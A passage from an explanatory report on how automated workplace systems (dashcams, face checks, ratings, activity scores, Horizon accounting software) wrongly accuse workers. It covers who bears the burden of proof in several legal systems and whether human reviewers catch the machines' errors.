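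The researchers also found two problems they had not set out to study. Lytx had switched off its in-cab alerts for rolling stops for all its customers because of a known problem with false alarms. Its website didn't mention this, and the researchers learned of it only by phoning the company. Samsara's camera missed all 39 trips without a seatbelt, and the researchers learned after the study that nobody had enabled that alert properly, although they had checked the settings with each vendor beforehand. This error would have helped a driver, but it suggests that an ordinary employer could easily have a wrong setting without knowing it.

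The conditions were also favourable. The weather was dry, and for the seatbelt trials the driver, a white man with glasses, wore a white shirt to make the belt stand out. That contrast was missing for the woman in Western Australia, whose sunlit belt blended into her top.

The same institute tested a Nauto camera on tasks the sponsor chose (*AI Dash Cam Performance Testing*, 2025). This test too measured how often and how quickly the camera gave alerts.

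LightMetrics, a vendor, has published the share of its drowsiness alerts that are correct, which is closer to what an accused driver needs to know. According to Automotive Fleet, the company says that 94% of these alerts are correct and that a new filter, which rechecks alerts on more powerful computers, raised this to 99.1% in early use by customers. These are the company's own figures for a product it is selling. The company also says in Work Truck that the industry's inaccurate alerts have led drivers and managers to stop taking such systems seriously, which is a useful admission but also part of its sales pitch.

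Even an accurate figure of this kind may not hold for another fleet, because it depends on how often drivers are drowsy. LightMetrics' older system gave 940 correct alerts and 60 false ones. If drivers were drowsy a tenth as often, the same hours on the road might produce 94 correct alerts and the same 60 false ones, so 39% of the alerts would be wrong. An employer who wants to discipline drivers based on these alerts would have to check a sample from its own vans.

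### Face checks and the Manjang case

Platforms use face checks to stop people from renting or lending their accounts to others. The app asks for a selfie, and software converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list from a stored photo. If the similarity is below a threshold, the platform flags the user as a possible impostor. When the selfie does show the account holder, engineers call the error a false non-match. It is a false positive for impostor detection, because the platform has flagged the right person.

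Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, England, in November 2019. He had repeated trouble with the app's face checks and lost access to the app in 2021, according to EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded his case. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that the union said the number of selfies he had to take for the app amounted to racial harassment.

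Manjang, who is black, brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation to an employment tribunal in October 2021. He argued that black drivers were less likely to pass the face checks. Uber Eats tried to have the claims thrown out. It said that human error unrelated to his race, not the software, had caused him to lose access, according to a note by the law firm BCLP (2024). Manjang maintained that no human had taken part in his checks, although Uber Eats said that its process involved people. He applied three times to amend his claims as the company disclosed more about its process, Biometric Update reports.

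The judge let the case continue, but the two sides settled in March 2024, eight months before the final hearing. Uber Eats paid an undisclosed sum, and Manjang got his account back. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, writes that "ethnically-biased" technology led to the suspension. Manjang alleged this, but BCLP points out that the tribunal never tested it.

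The case is still good evidence of a mistake, because Uber's own defence was that an error had caused Manjang's loss of access. Whether a person or the software had made the error remained in dispute. Manjang could not tell from outside the company, and he needed a regulator, a union and almost two and a half years to get as far as he did.

There is no public figure for how often Uber's checks reject the right person. The union has been collecting cases from other couriers, which may show that the problem is not unique to Manjang, but complaints alone are not enough to calculate a rate.

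### How rare errors reach most workers

A driver may pass a particular speed camera twice a day, whereas workplace systems can check the same person continually. Suppose that each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent worker, and that she goes through eight checks a day for 250 days, or 2,000 a year. If the errors are independent, meaning that one has no bearing on the next, her chance of getting through the year without a false alert is

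0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135.

Innocent workers will get an average of two false alerts each in the first year. About 86% will get at least one, and about 32% will get three or more. An employer that dismissed people after three alerts would therefore dismiss almost a third of its innocent workers that year.

Real errors are rarely independent. A stored photo that is too dark will affect every selfie compared with it, and a badly mounted camera will misread the same driver every day. As an extreme case, suppose the system wrongly flags 1% of workers in one out of every ten checks and never wrongly flags anyone else. The average false positive rate is still 0.1%, so the total number of false alerts is the same. But the chance that a randomly chosen worker gets at least one falls from 86% to 1%, and the affected workers get about 200 each.

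When errors cluster, most people are spared, but the rest are much worse off because repeated alerts look like proof. Ten false alerts caused by the same bad photo are little better as evidence than one. If errors were independent, a manager would be right to find ten alerts convincing, because ten false ones in a row would be practically impossible. A courier who complains after her tenth failed check will seem less credible than someone who has failed once, even though a bad photo may be causing the failures.

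An employer can look for this by counting alerts per worker. If errors were independent and occurred at the rate above, hardly any innocent worker would get more than eight alerts in a year. A worker with 50 either keeps breaking the rules or has a face, vehicle or photo that the system keeps misreading. The count can't distinguish these cases, but the employer can use it to decide whose recordings to review first.

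### Fraud, background and document checks

Fraud detection software combines clues from several sources into a risk score. A delivery platform might compare a courier's location with the customer's address and look for sudden jumps in location that suggest a faked signal, or for an account in use on two phones. A high score may lead the platform to withhold a payment or deactivate the account, but each clue has innocent explanations. Location signals drift among tall buildings, and a courier whose battery has died may borrow a phone.

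Training software on its own past decisions can also hide its mistakes. If a platform treats every deactivated account as confirmed fraud and uses those cases to improve the software, couriers who were wrongly deactivated but gave up on appealing will count as examples of fraud, and the software will become better at finding people like them.

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, the Indian study of gig work, found that platforms use selfies and location tracking to prevent fraud. Its interviews with 16 workers and 21 others, such as people from platform companies, include complaints of deactivation without due process and of penalties for delays caused by traffic. In warehouses, rigid targets took no account of floods or heat. Systems like these can record a late delivery correctly and still judge the worker wrongly because they ignore the cause. The study gives no error rates, and platforms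 do not usually publish any for fraud detection, partly because they fear the details would help fraudsters.

Background checks are the most likely source of identity errors. The software searches court or police records for entries that match an applicant's name and date of birth, which may not be enough to identify one person. Suppose a country has 30,000 men called John Smith aged between 18 and 78. Those 60 years contain about 22,000 possible birth dates, so each John Smith shares his with more than one other on average. If a tenth of them have a criminal record, an applicant with no record has about a one in eight chance of matching somebody else's. Checking a middle name or an old address would usually show whether the record belongs to the applicant.

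Document checks are simpler. Software reads the expiry date from a photo of a driving licence and blocks the account once that date has passed. Glare can make it read 2028 as 2023, which is a measurement error. Software set to read dates in the American order will read 3 April as 4 March and lock the driver out a month early. This configuration error affects every driver whose expiry date has a day and month that could be swapped.

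### Customer ratings

A rating system collects scores from customers, works out an average or a share of positive ratings, and compares the result with a cut-off. Workers who fall below it may lose bonuses, priority for jobs or access to the app. Often the penalty is less visible. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, a "Job Success Score" affects how high a person appears in clients' search results. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who gradually stop receiving invitations. They cannot tell whether the cause is a lower ranking, falling demand or a change to their own profile, and they receive no notice of a decision they could contest.

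A cut-off can fail good workers by chance alone if it covers only a few ratings. Suppose that 88% of a courier's customers would approve of her work, and that the platform requires approval in at least 85% of her last ten ratings. She is good enough by the platform's own standard. But 85% of ten is 8.5, so she actually needs nine. Her chance of getting nine or ten is

0.88^10 + 10 × 0.12 × 0.88^9 ≈ 0.66.

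She therefore fails about 34% of the time. The table shows what happens if the platform counts more ratings. It also includes a courier whose true approval rate is 80% and who should fail.

| Ratings counted | Approvals needed | Courier with 88% fails | Courier with 80% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 34% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 21% | 41% |
| 100 | 85 | 14% | 13% |
| 500 | 425 | 2% | 0.2% |

With ten ratings, the rule hardly distinguishes between the two couriers. It does much better with 500, but a platform that waited for that many would be slow to notice when a courier's work got worse. The platform could reasonably investigate after a short run of bad ratings, as long as it did not treat them as proof of poor work.

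The platform will probably also apply the rule more than once. If it looks at ten separate batches of ten ratings, the better courier has more than a 98% chance of failing at least one. Checking after every new rating can only increase that chance. If she keeps working, she is likely to be deactivated eventually, even if her approval rate never falls.

These calculations assume ratings are independent, and again they may not be. If a restaurant is slow one evening, five customers in a row may blame the courier, so half of her last ten ratings will reflect one event she could not control. Ratings also depend partly on what customers think of the price, the food or the app.

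### Activity scores and the wrong metric

In Amazon's warehouses, workers scan the barcodes on products and on their own badges, which the system uses to calculate how fast each person works. A long gap between scans looks like idleness. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying these warehouses, following workers' online communities and interviewing 16 workers. They found discrepancies between the labour the system tracked and the labour people had done, which a human had to resolve. They do not estimate how common these discrepancies were.

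Office monitoring software works in a similar way. It counts keystrokes and mouse movements and marks someone as idle after a few minutes without any. It would mark a lawyer as idle if she spent 40 minutes reading a printed contract, but count a colleague as busy for nudging the mouse now and then. These scores have no published error rate either, and it is not obvious what should count as an error. A vendor could truthfully claim almost perfect accuracy at detecting an unmoving mouse, even if the software often misjudged whether people were working.

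The fifth kind of error is a metric that does not measure what the employer cares about. This is less of a problem in traffic enforcement because the law usually forbids what the camera measures, such as driving above 30 mph. Employers care about things that are harder to count, such as useful work or safe driving, and count scans or camera events instead. Workers then adapt to what is counted, as the Amazon drivers did when they stopped twice at each junction. Cheon and Erickson describe warehouse workers who used what they called "tricks" to cope with the tracking.

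All five kinds of error could lie behind the same entry in a log. Suppose that a warehouse system reports that a worker was idle for 20 minutes:

| Kind of error | What happened in the 20 minutes | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Her scanner lost its connection and 12 scans never reached the system | The scanner's memory, or stock records |
| Configuration | The system still had last month's break times | The current rota |
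| Identity | A colleague was using her login by mistake | Door records showing who was on shift |
| Context | A supervisor sent her to help someone who was hurt | The supervisor's account |
| Wrong metric | She restacked unsafe boxes, which is part of her job but produces no scans | Records of accidents and breakages |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. In the context row, one unusual fact explains one gap, and the case is settled once the employer knows it. When the metric is wrong, the gap will recur every time she does that part of her job properly. An appeal is a poor way to correct a wrong metric, because a reviewer who checks the accusation against the log will find that they match. She may win if the reviewer is willing to ask what she was doing, but she and anyone else who restacks the boxes will keep losing points until the employer changes what it counts.

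## Who has to prove what when a machine accuses a worker?

A warehouse worker whose log wrongly shows 20 idle minutes may lose her job in one country and suffer little harm in another. Much depends on who has to prove the facts when she disputes the log. A traffic authority must usually show at least that a camera recorded a car breaking a published rule, but many employers don't have to show that a machine recorded a worker breaking one.

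### Four starting points

Employees have the least protection under employment at will, the default in every US state except Montana. An employer can dismiss someone at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. Showing that the alert was false would not help Maya, the van driver whose camera mistook a glasses case for a phone. She would need evidence that the company dismissed her for an illegal reason, such as her race.

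In discrimination cases, US courts often divide the burden of proof much as they do for car owners. Once Maya has shown enough to raise a suspicion, the company has only a burden of production, which it can meet by giving the alert as its reason. Maya has the burden of persuasion, so she must convince the court that the alert was a pretext. Many courts reject such claims if the employer honestly believed its reason, even if that belief was mistaken.

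Most American union contracts allow dismissal only for "just cause". If Maya's union took her case to arbitration, the company would have to convince the arbitrator that she had been using a phone and that dismissal was a fair penalty. Arbitrators usually require the company to show that a breach is more likely than not, but some demand clear and convincing evidence when the accusation would ruin a worker's reputation, as an accusation of theft would.

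Unfair dismissal laws fall between these two, but they differ on whether the tribunal must find that the misconduct happened. A British employer must show why it dismissed someone, and the tribunal then decides whether it acted reasonably. Under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), an employer alleging misconduct must genuinely believe the allegation, have reasonable grounds for that belief and have investigated reasonably, but it does not have to prove that the misconduct happened. In Australia, the tribunal decides for itself whether it happened. A convincing false alert can give a British manager reasonable grounds for believing something untrue, so Maya could lose despite being innocent.

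Self-employed app workers generally cannot use unfair dismissal law. They depend on a contract the platform wrote, which often lets it suspend an account on suspicion alone. A worker who sues has to show that the platform broke the contract or the law. A few places, including Seattle and Australia, now give app workers a specific right to challenge deactivation.

Suppose nobody can tell from the clip what Maya was holding. The table shows who would probably lose and how she might get to see the clip.

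| Maya's position | Who loses if the facts stay unclear | How she could see the clip |
|---|---|---|
| At-will employee in the US | Maya | Usually only by suing |
| US employee with a "just cause" contract | The company | Her union can demand evidence relevant to the grievance |
| Employee in Britain | Maya, if the company's belief was reasonable | A data protection request, or a tribunal order |
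| Employee in Australia | The company, in practice | Through the tribunal |
| Self-employed app worker | Usually Maya | A data protection request in Europe, but often only a lawsuit or arbitration in the US |

The British row applies only if Maya has worked there for two years, a requirement that falls to six months in January 2027.

### The Post Office Horizon case

For years, Britain's Post Office relied on faulty accounting software to accuse its branch operators. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of its branches under contract. The Post Office introduced the software, Fujitsu's Horizon, nationally from 1999.

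Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the money in the branch. If Horizon's total was higher, the branch had a shortfall. Somebody might have stolen the money or given a customer too much change, but the same gap would appear if Horizon's total was wrong. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen stuck, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000. It therefore showed a shortfall of £24,000, although no money was missing.

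The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they repay unexplained shortfalls. Horizon gave them no way to record a dispute, and they could not start the next accounting period without paying or accepting the debt. Some paid from their savings. Others typed in cash figures that matched Horizon's so that they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of stealing about £36,000.

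Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, fought a civil claim by the Post Office for about £26,000 without a lawyer. The High Court held in 2007 that because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In criminal cases the prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a change in the law of evidence had made this easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly and that any faults had not affected the output, as Baroness Chakrabarti explains in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that prosecuting would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate,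 according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing section 69, and Law Gazette reports that the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

In theory, subpostmasters had only to produce some evidence of a fault. But that evidence lay in Fujitsu's fault records and in detailed transaction data. The transaction data mattered for the same reason that raw data matter in Germany's speeding cases. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's problems before her trial in 2010. The Post Office resisted, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of the system. Misra was pregnant when the court sent her to prison for 15 months on a conviction for stealing £74,000. In many other cases,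 the Post Office had not checked the transaction data itself because it never obtained them from Fujitsu.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, an increase from about 8 a year to more than 50. The Post Office could interpret this as Horizon catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed. Faulty software could also have caused the increase, and no one could tell from the totals alone which explanation was right.

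Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained defects that could cause apparent shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. By early 2024, individual appeals had cleared only about 100 people. Parliament then quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024.

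The Act identified convictions by features that were easy to check, such as the offence, the dates, the prosecutor and whether the branch used Horizon. This probably cleared some guilty people along with the innocent, as when English police dropped speeding cases in bulk. The Act also left out subpostmasters prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, and reviews of those cases were still under way in late July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

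### Should courts still presume that computers work?

In January 2025, the UK government asked for views on the presumption through its *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). DIGIT reports that the government has suggested courts might treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. This distinction seems sensible, because a person writes a text message and the phone only stores it, whereas a Horizon shortfall existed only because software had calculated it.

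The government also argues that the injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. There is some truth in this, and the old rule was not very demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills worked properly, and the Post Office could have found somebody to say the same about Horizon. But under the old rule the prosecution would have had to offer such evidence in every case that relied on Horizon's figures, even when the defendant did not know what to ask for. The defence could also have questioned the person who gave an untrue assurance.

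The other objection is delay. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the justice ministry's concern that having to prove that any computer device was working could slow down cases. A court could limit the extra work by requiring more proof only when the software's calculation is the main evidence of guilt.

In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. The campaign group JUSTICE supported it in a briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Chakrabarti withdrew it after a debate in which, by her account, the minister had hinted at a possible compromise over cases where computer evidence is decisive. That left the presumption in place, and she urged the government to propose something at the bill's next stage. The courts service's own systems have also had a bug that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost, according to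 Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

### Uber's speed records

In September 2026 an Australian ruling held missing records against the company that should have produced them. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that three passengers complained about the same Uber driver within four months. One said he went nearly 50 km/h over the limit and swerved and drove into potholes while texting and using YouTube. The other two accused him of speeding while using Instagram or making phone calls. Uber deactivated him, and he took his case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal. He denied the allegations, pointed to a spotless record over 6,000 trips and suggested the passengers had probably been drunk.

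Uber said its records showed a driver travelling at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. Commissioner Stephen Crawford would not rely on those speeds without adequate raw driving data. None of the passengers testified, whereas the driver's evidence held up in cross-examination. Crawford also found that Uber had given the driver too little detail about the complaints to answer them properly. He ordered Uber to reinstate the driver.

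The demand for raw data was reasonable. If an app calculates speed from two positions recorded one second apart, an error of about nine metres in the distance between them is enough to make 60 km/h look like 93 km/h. If the positions were ten seconds apart, the error would have to be about 92 metres. A list of positions and times could therefore show whether a high speed was a brief glitch or lasted for several streets. Someone would also have to check the speed limits, since an out-of-date map can make a legal speed look dangerous.

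Crawford's explanation of the complaints is less convincing. He thought it conceivable that the three passengers had taken a dislike to the driver for a range of reasons. Dislike could easily explain one complaint, but all three passengers described similar behaviour, and Uber's figures, though rough, supported the complaint each time.

Uber appealed, and by 21 September it had asked for a stay, which would suspend the order to reinstate the driver. It objected that Crawford had decided the case from written material without hearing live evidence, although his decision depended largely on whether the driver was believable. It also said that he had disregarded the security risks of identifying the passengers and played down the danger of putting the driver back on the road. The concern about identification is reasonable, because a driver may know where a passenger lives, but Uber did not need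 any passenger's help to produce its own driving data.

Other Uber drivers have won reinstatement. In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), the Fair Work Commission found that Uber had deactivated a driver unfairly and without complying with the official deactivation code. However, in a case summarised in Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), the commission dismissed a claim from a driver who had likewise received three complaints about his driving.

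### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates how a company reaches a decision but does not specify who must prove the accusation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, writes that Article 22 bars companies from letting an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

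In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. No human took part in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

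Because the rule concerns procedure, the regulator did not have to show that any driver was innocent. Uber could have broken the law even if the driver it suspended had committed fraud. Article 22 also does not guarantee that a human decision will be correct. It applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so some decisions that involve software fall outside it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an employer might not escape Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever score a vendor supplies.

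Australia's Fair Work Commission has reached a similar position under unfair deactivation law. Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats driver in Canberra, met an 85% target after his final warning, but an algorithm removed him anyway. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that in April 2026 three members of the commission ruled in his favour, finding that algorithms cannot replace human judgment in dismissals over performance.

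The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. She had to be able to understand it, so a complex formula would not be sufficient. It might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

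An explanation like this could reveal wrong data, such as somebody else's debt or, for a driver, somebody else's trips. It is less useful when the data are right but the conclusion is wrong. In Maya's glasses case, for example, learning that a different object would have raised no alert does not prove what she was holding. The ruling may help more with secrecy, because a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

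### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets out more specific duties for companies that organise work through apps:

- A human being must decide whether to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.
- The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- If she asks for a review, the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.
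- If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

The last duty covers the repair stage, which ordinary appeals often leave out. The directive also requires that national courts be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it controls, even if confidential.

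The best-known rebuttable presumption in the EU's Platform Work Directive concerns employment status. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that if a platform controls people's work, the law presumes that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive does not require the platform to prove a worker's misconduct, but the presumption can still change who has to prove it, because a courier who counts as an employee can use her country's dismissal law.

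Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country passes a law implementing it, so most app workers in the EU do not yet have these rights in practice.

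### American state laws

American states have mostly required employers to inform workers, without changing who has to prove an accusation. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. California has explicitly applied its discrimination rules to automated decisions since October 2025. Employers there must keep the related records for four years, which should help workers who can show they have a claim.

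Laws on warehouse quotas are more useful to someone whose scanner has recorded her work wrongly. California has had one since 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have followed. In California, employers must disclose quotas in writing and may not punish workers for missing an undisclosed one. A worker who believes that a quota has deprived her of breaks or violated safety rules can request 90 days of her own speed data. If her employer penalises her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. But the employer does not have to prove that its speed data are right.

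Washington, Colorado and Minnesota also require ride-hailing companies to offer deactivated drivers some form of appeal.

### How sure should a company be?

Legal standards of proof say how sure a tribunal must be, but a company has to decide whether to act long before any tribunal sees the case. Let p be the probability that the worker committed the breach. Let C1 be the cost of punishing an innocent worker and C2 the cost of missing a real breach. A sanction then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C2. The sanction is the better choice only if

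(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If a wrongful sanction is as bad as a missed breach, the threshold for sanctioning a worker is a 50% probability that the breach happened, which matches the balance of probabilities. If a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

The imaginary camera described earlier had a false positive rate of 0.1%. When 1% of drivers broke the rule, 90.6% of its flags were right, so a single flag barely passed the 90% threshold. When only 0.2% of drivers broke the rule, 65.6% of its flags were right, so an employer using the same camera would need more evidence before punishing anyone.

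The threshold also depends heavily on the accusation. The next table assumes that deactivation costs an innocent driver £9,000, perhaps four months' earnings. For dangerous driving, it assumes that leaving a guilty driver on the road adds a 1% chance of a £2 million crash, an expected cost of £20,000.

| Accusation | C1 | C2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | £9,000 | £100 | 98.9% |
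| Minor safety breach | £9,000 | £1,000 | 90% |
| Dangerous driving with passengers | £9,000 | £20,000 | 31% |

Concern for passenger safety lowers the threshold by raising C2, but the driver's loss of livelihood raises C1 and therefore the threshold. If a deactivated driver would also lose his leased car and his home, C1 might be £30,000, and the threshold for dangerous driving would rise from 31% to 60%.

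On the table's figures, Uber and the Fair Work Commission could agree on the evidence and still reach opposite decisions. If both thought there was a 40% chance that a driver had been dangerous, deactivating him would minimise the expected cost, but the commission would have to find that the misconduct was not proven. Uber's complaint about safety therefore cannot be dismissed as self-interest. But a 31% threshold is uncomfortable, because more than two-thirds of the drivers deactivated for only just reaching it would be innocent. The formula also compares deactivating a driver only with doing nothing, and a company can often do better by suspending him on full pay for a few days while it examines the raw data.

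A high threshold also fails to protect a worker if the decision-maker gets p wrong. Criminal courts required the Post Office to prove its cases beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption allowed them to take Horizon's accuracy for granted.

Companies also have a financial reason to set the threshold too low, because the innocent worker bears most of C1. Suppose a wrongful deactivation costs the platform only £200, for recruiting a replacement, while missing a dangerous driver costs it the full £20,000. Its own threshold is then about 1%. A duty to compensate wrongly deactivated drivers would raise the threshold, but only to the extent that drivers actually get the money. If one in ten recovers the £9,000, the platform's expected cost of a wrongful deactivation rises to £1,100 and its threshold to just 5%. If all of them did, the threshold would be about 32%.

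## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

A company that wants to be 90% sure before it suspends a driver usually asks a person to check the machine's finding. Sometimes this works well. In Queensland and Victoria, reviewers throw out about 19 of every 20 phone and seatbelt cases that the cameras' software flags. But New York's reviewers approved hundreds of bus-lane tickets for legally parked cars, and people in several experiments accepted suggestions they could have recognized as wrong.

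### What a reviewer needs

Whoever reviews the suspension of Maya, the van driver, starts with a clip that the software has labelled "handheld phone". If the picture is too dark to tell a phone from a glasses case, watching it again will not help. The reviewer needs evidence the software did not use, such as a record of when the phone was locked, or Maya's own account. Face checks have the same problem. A reviewer who compares a selfie with the same bad stored photo the software used may well reach the same wrong answer.

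Finding such evidence takes time. The police officers who reviewed 1,000 to 1,200 speeding tickets a day in Baltimore would have had less than half a minute for each. That may be long enough to notice that a car is standing still, but not to obtain phone records. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, from ceremonial review, which is only a formal sign-off. It warns that review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too many cases or the machine's output is fluent enough.

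Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the machine. If a manager questions every reversal but never an approval, it is safer for the reviewer to approve the machine's decision, whatever the clip shows.

Feedback is harder to arrange because reviewers hear about some mistakes more than others. If a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous driver, she may learn of it through a crash and an inquiry. But a driver whose suspension is wrongly upheld may find other work, and the reviewer will go on believing she was right.

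### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this leads people to overlook problems the machine has not flagged and to act on its bad advice. For a worker who faces a false accusation, the greater danger is that a reviewer will act on bad advice. The report adds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

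In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make decisions from pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and that in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In a 2022 critique of human oversight policies, Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so requiring it can make a faulty algorithm look safer than it is. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they relied on it. Legal work such as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) still cites his critique.

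A much larger experiment has since tested why people let errors through. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 American adults check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggested figures, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right, whether people had to do extra work to correct an error they had flagged, and whether accurate answers earned a bonus.

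People corrected fewer errors when correcting one meant more work. Bonuses had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, surveyed a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts, who accepted too many bad suggestions. An employer that requires a written justification to clear a worker, but only a click to uphold the flag, recreates the condition in which people corrected fewer errors. It could instead require a written reason for both decisions.

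Reviewers' beliefs about the machine's accuracy also matter. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on reviewing AI-drafted briefs, where the true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in every review. Across all versions of the experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and had looked up no such line in the 16 reviews where they missed the error. These results may not carry over to people who review suspensions, but they are a good reason not to tell reviewers that a system is "99.9% accurate", a figure that can hide many false flags.

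Some people check and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants wearing eye-tracking glasses completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's work had no defect, some had an obvious one, and some had a silent one that caused no visible failure. The study separately measured how careful people thought they had been, what they did to check the work, and whether they fixed the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study of this kind in which 36 participants were confident but missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. Similarly, a reviewer could confirm that Maya's clip is in focus and has the right date without learning anything about the object in her hand.

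### When review does help

People do not always show automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowdwork site for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

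The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review properly, but Beck and colleagues' result on bonuses makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Knowing the subject may matter more, because an expert can compare the machine's answer with her own.

Rates of automation bias can also be fairly low. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public AI advice on identifying aircraft, and classified fewer than 10% of results in either group as automation bias. However, it counted only cases in which people followed wrong advice, and an aircraft silhouette is easier to check than a courier's reasons for being late.

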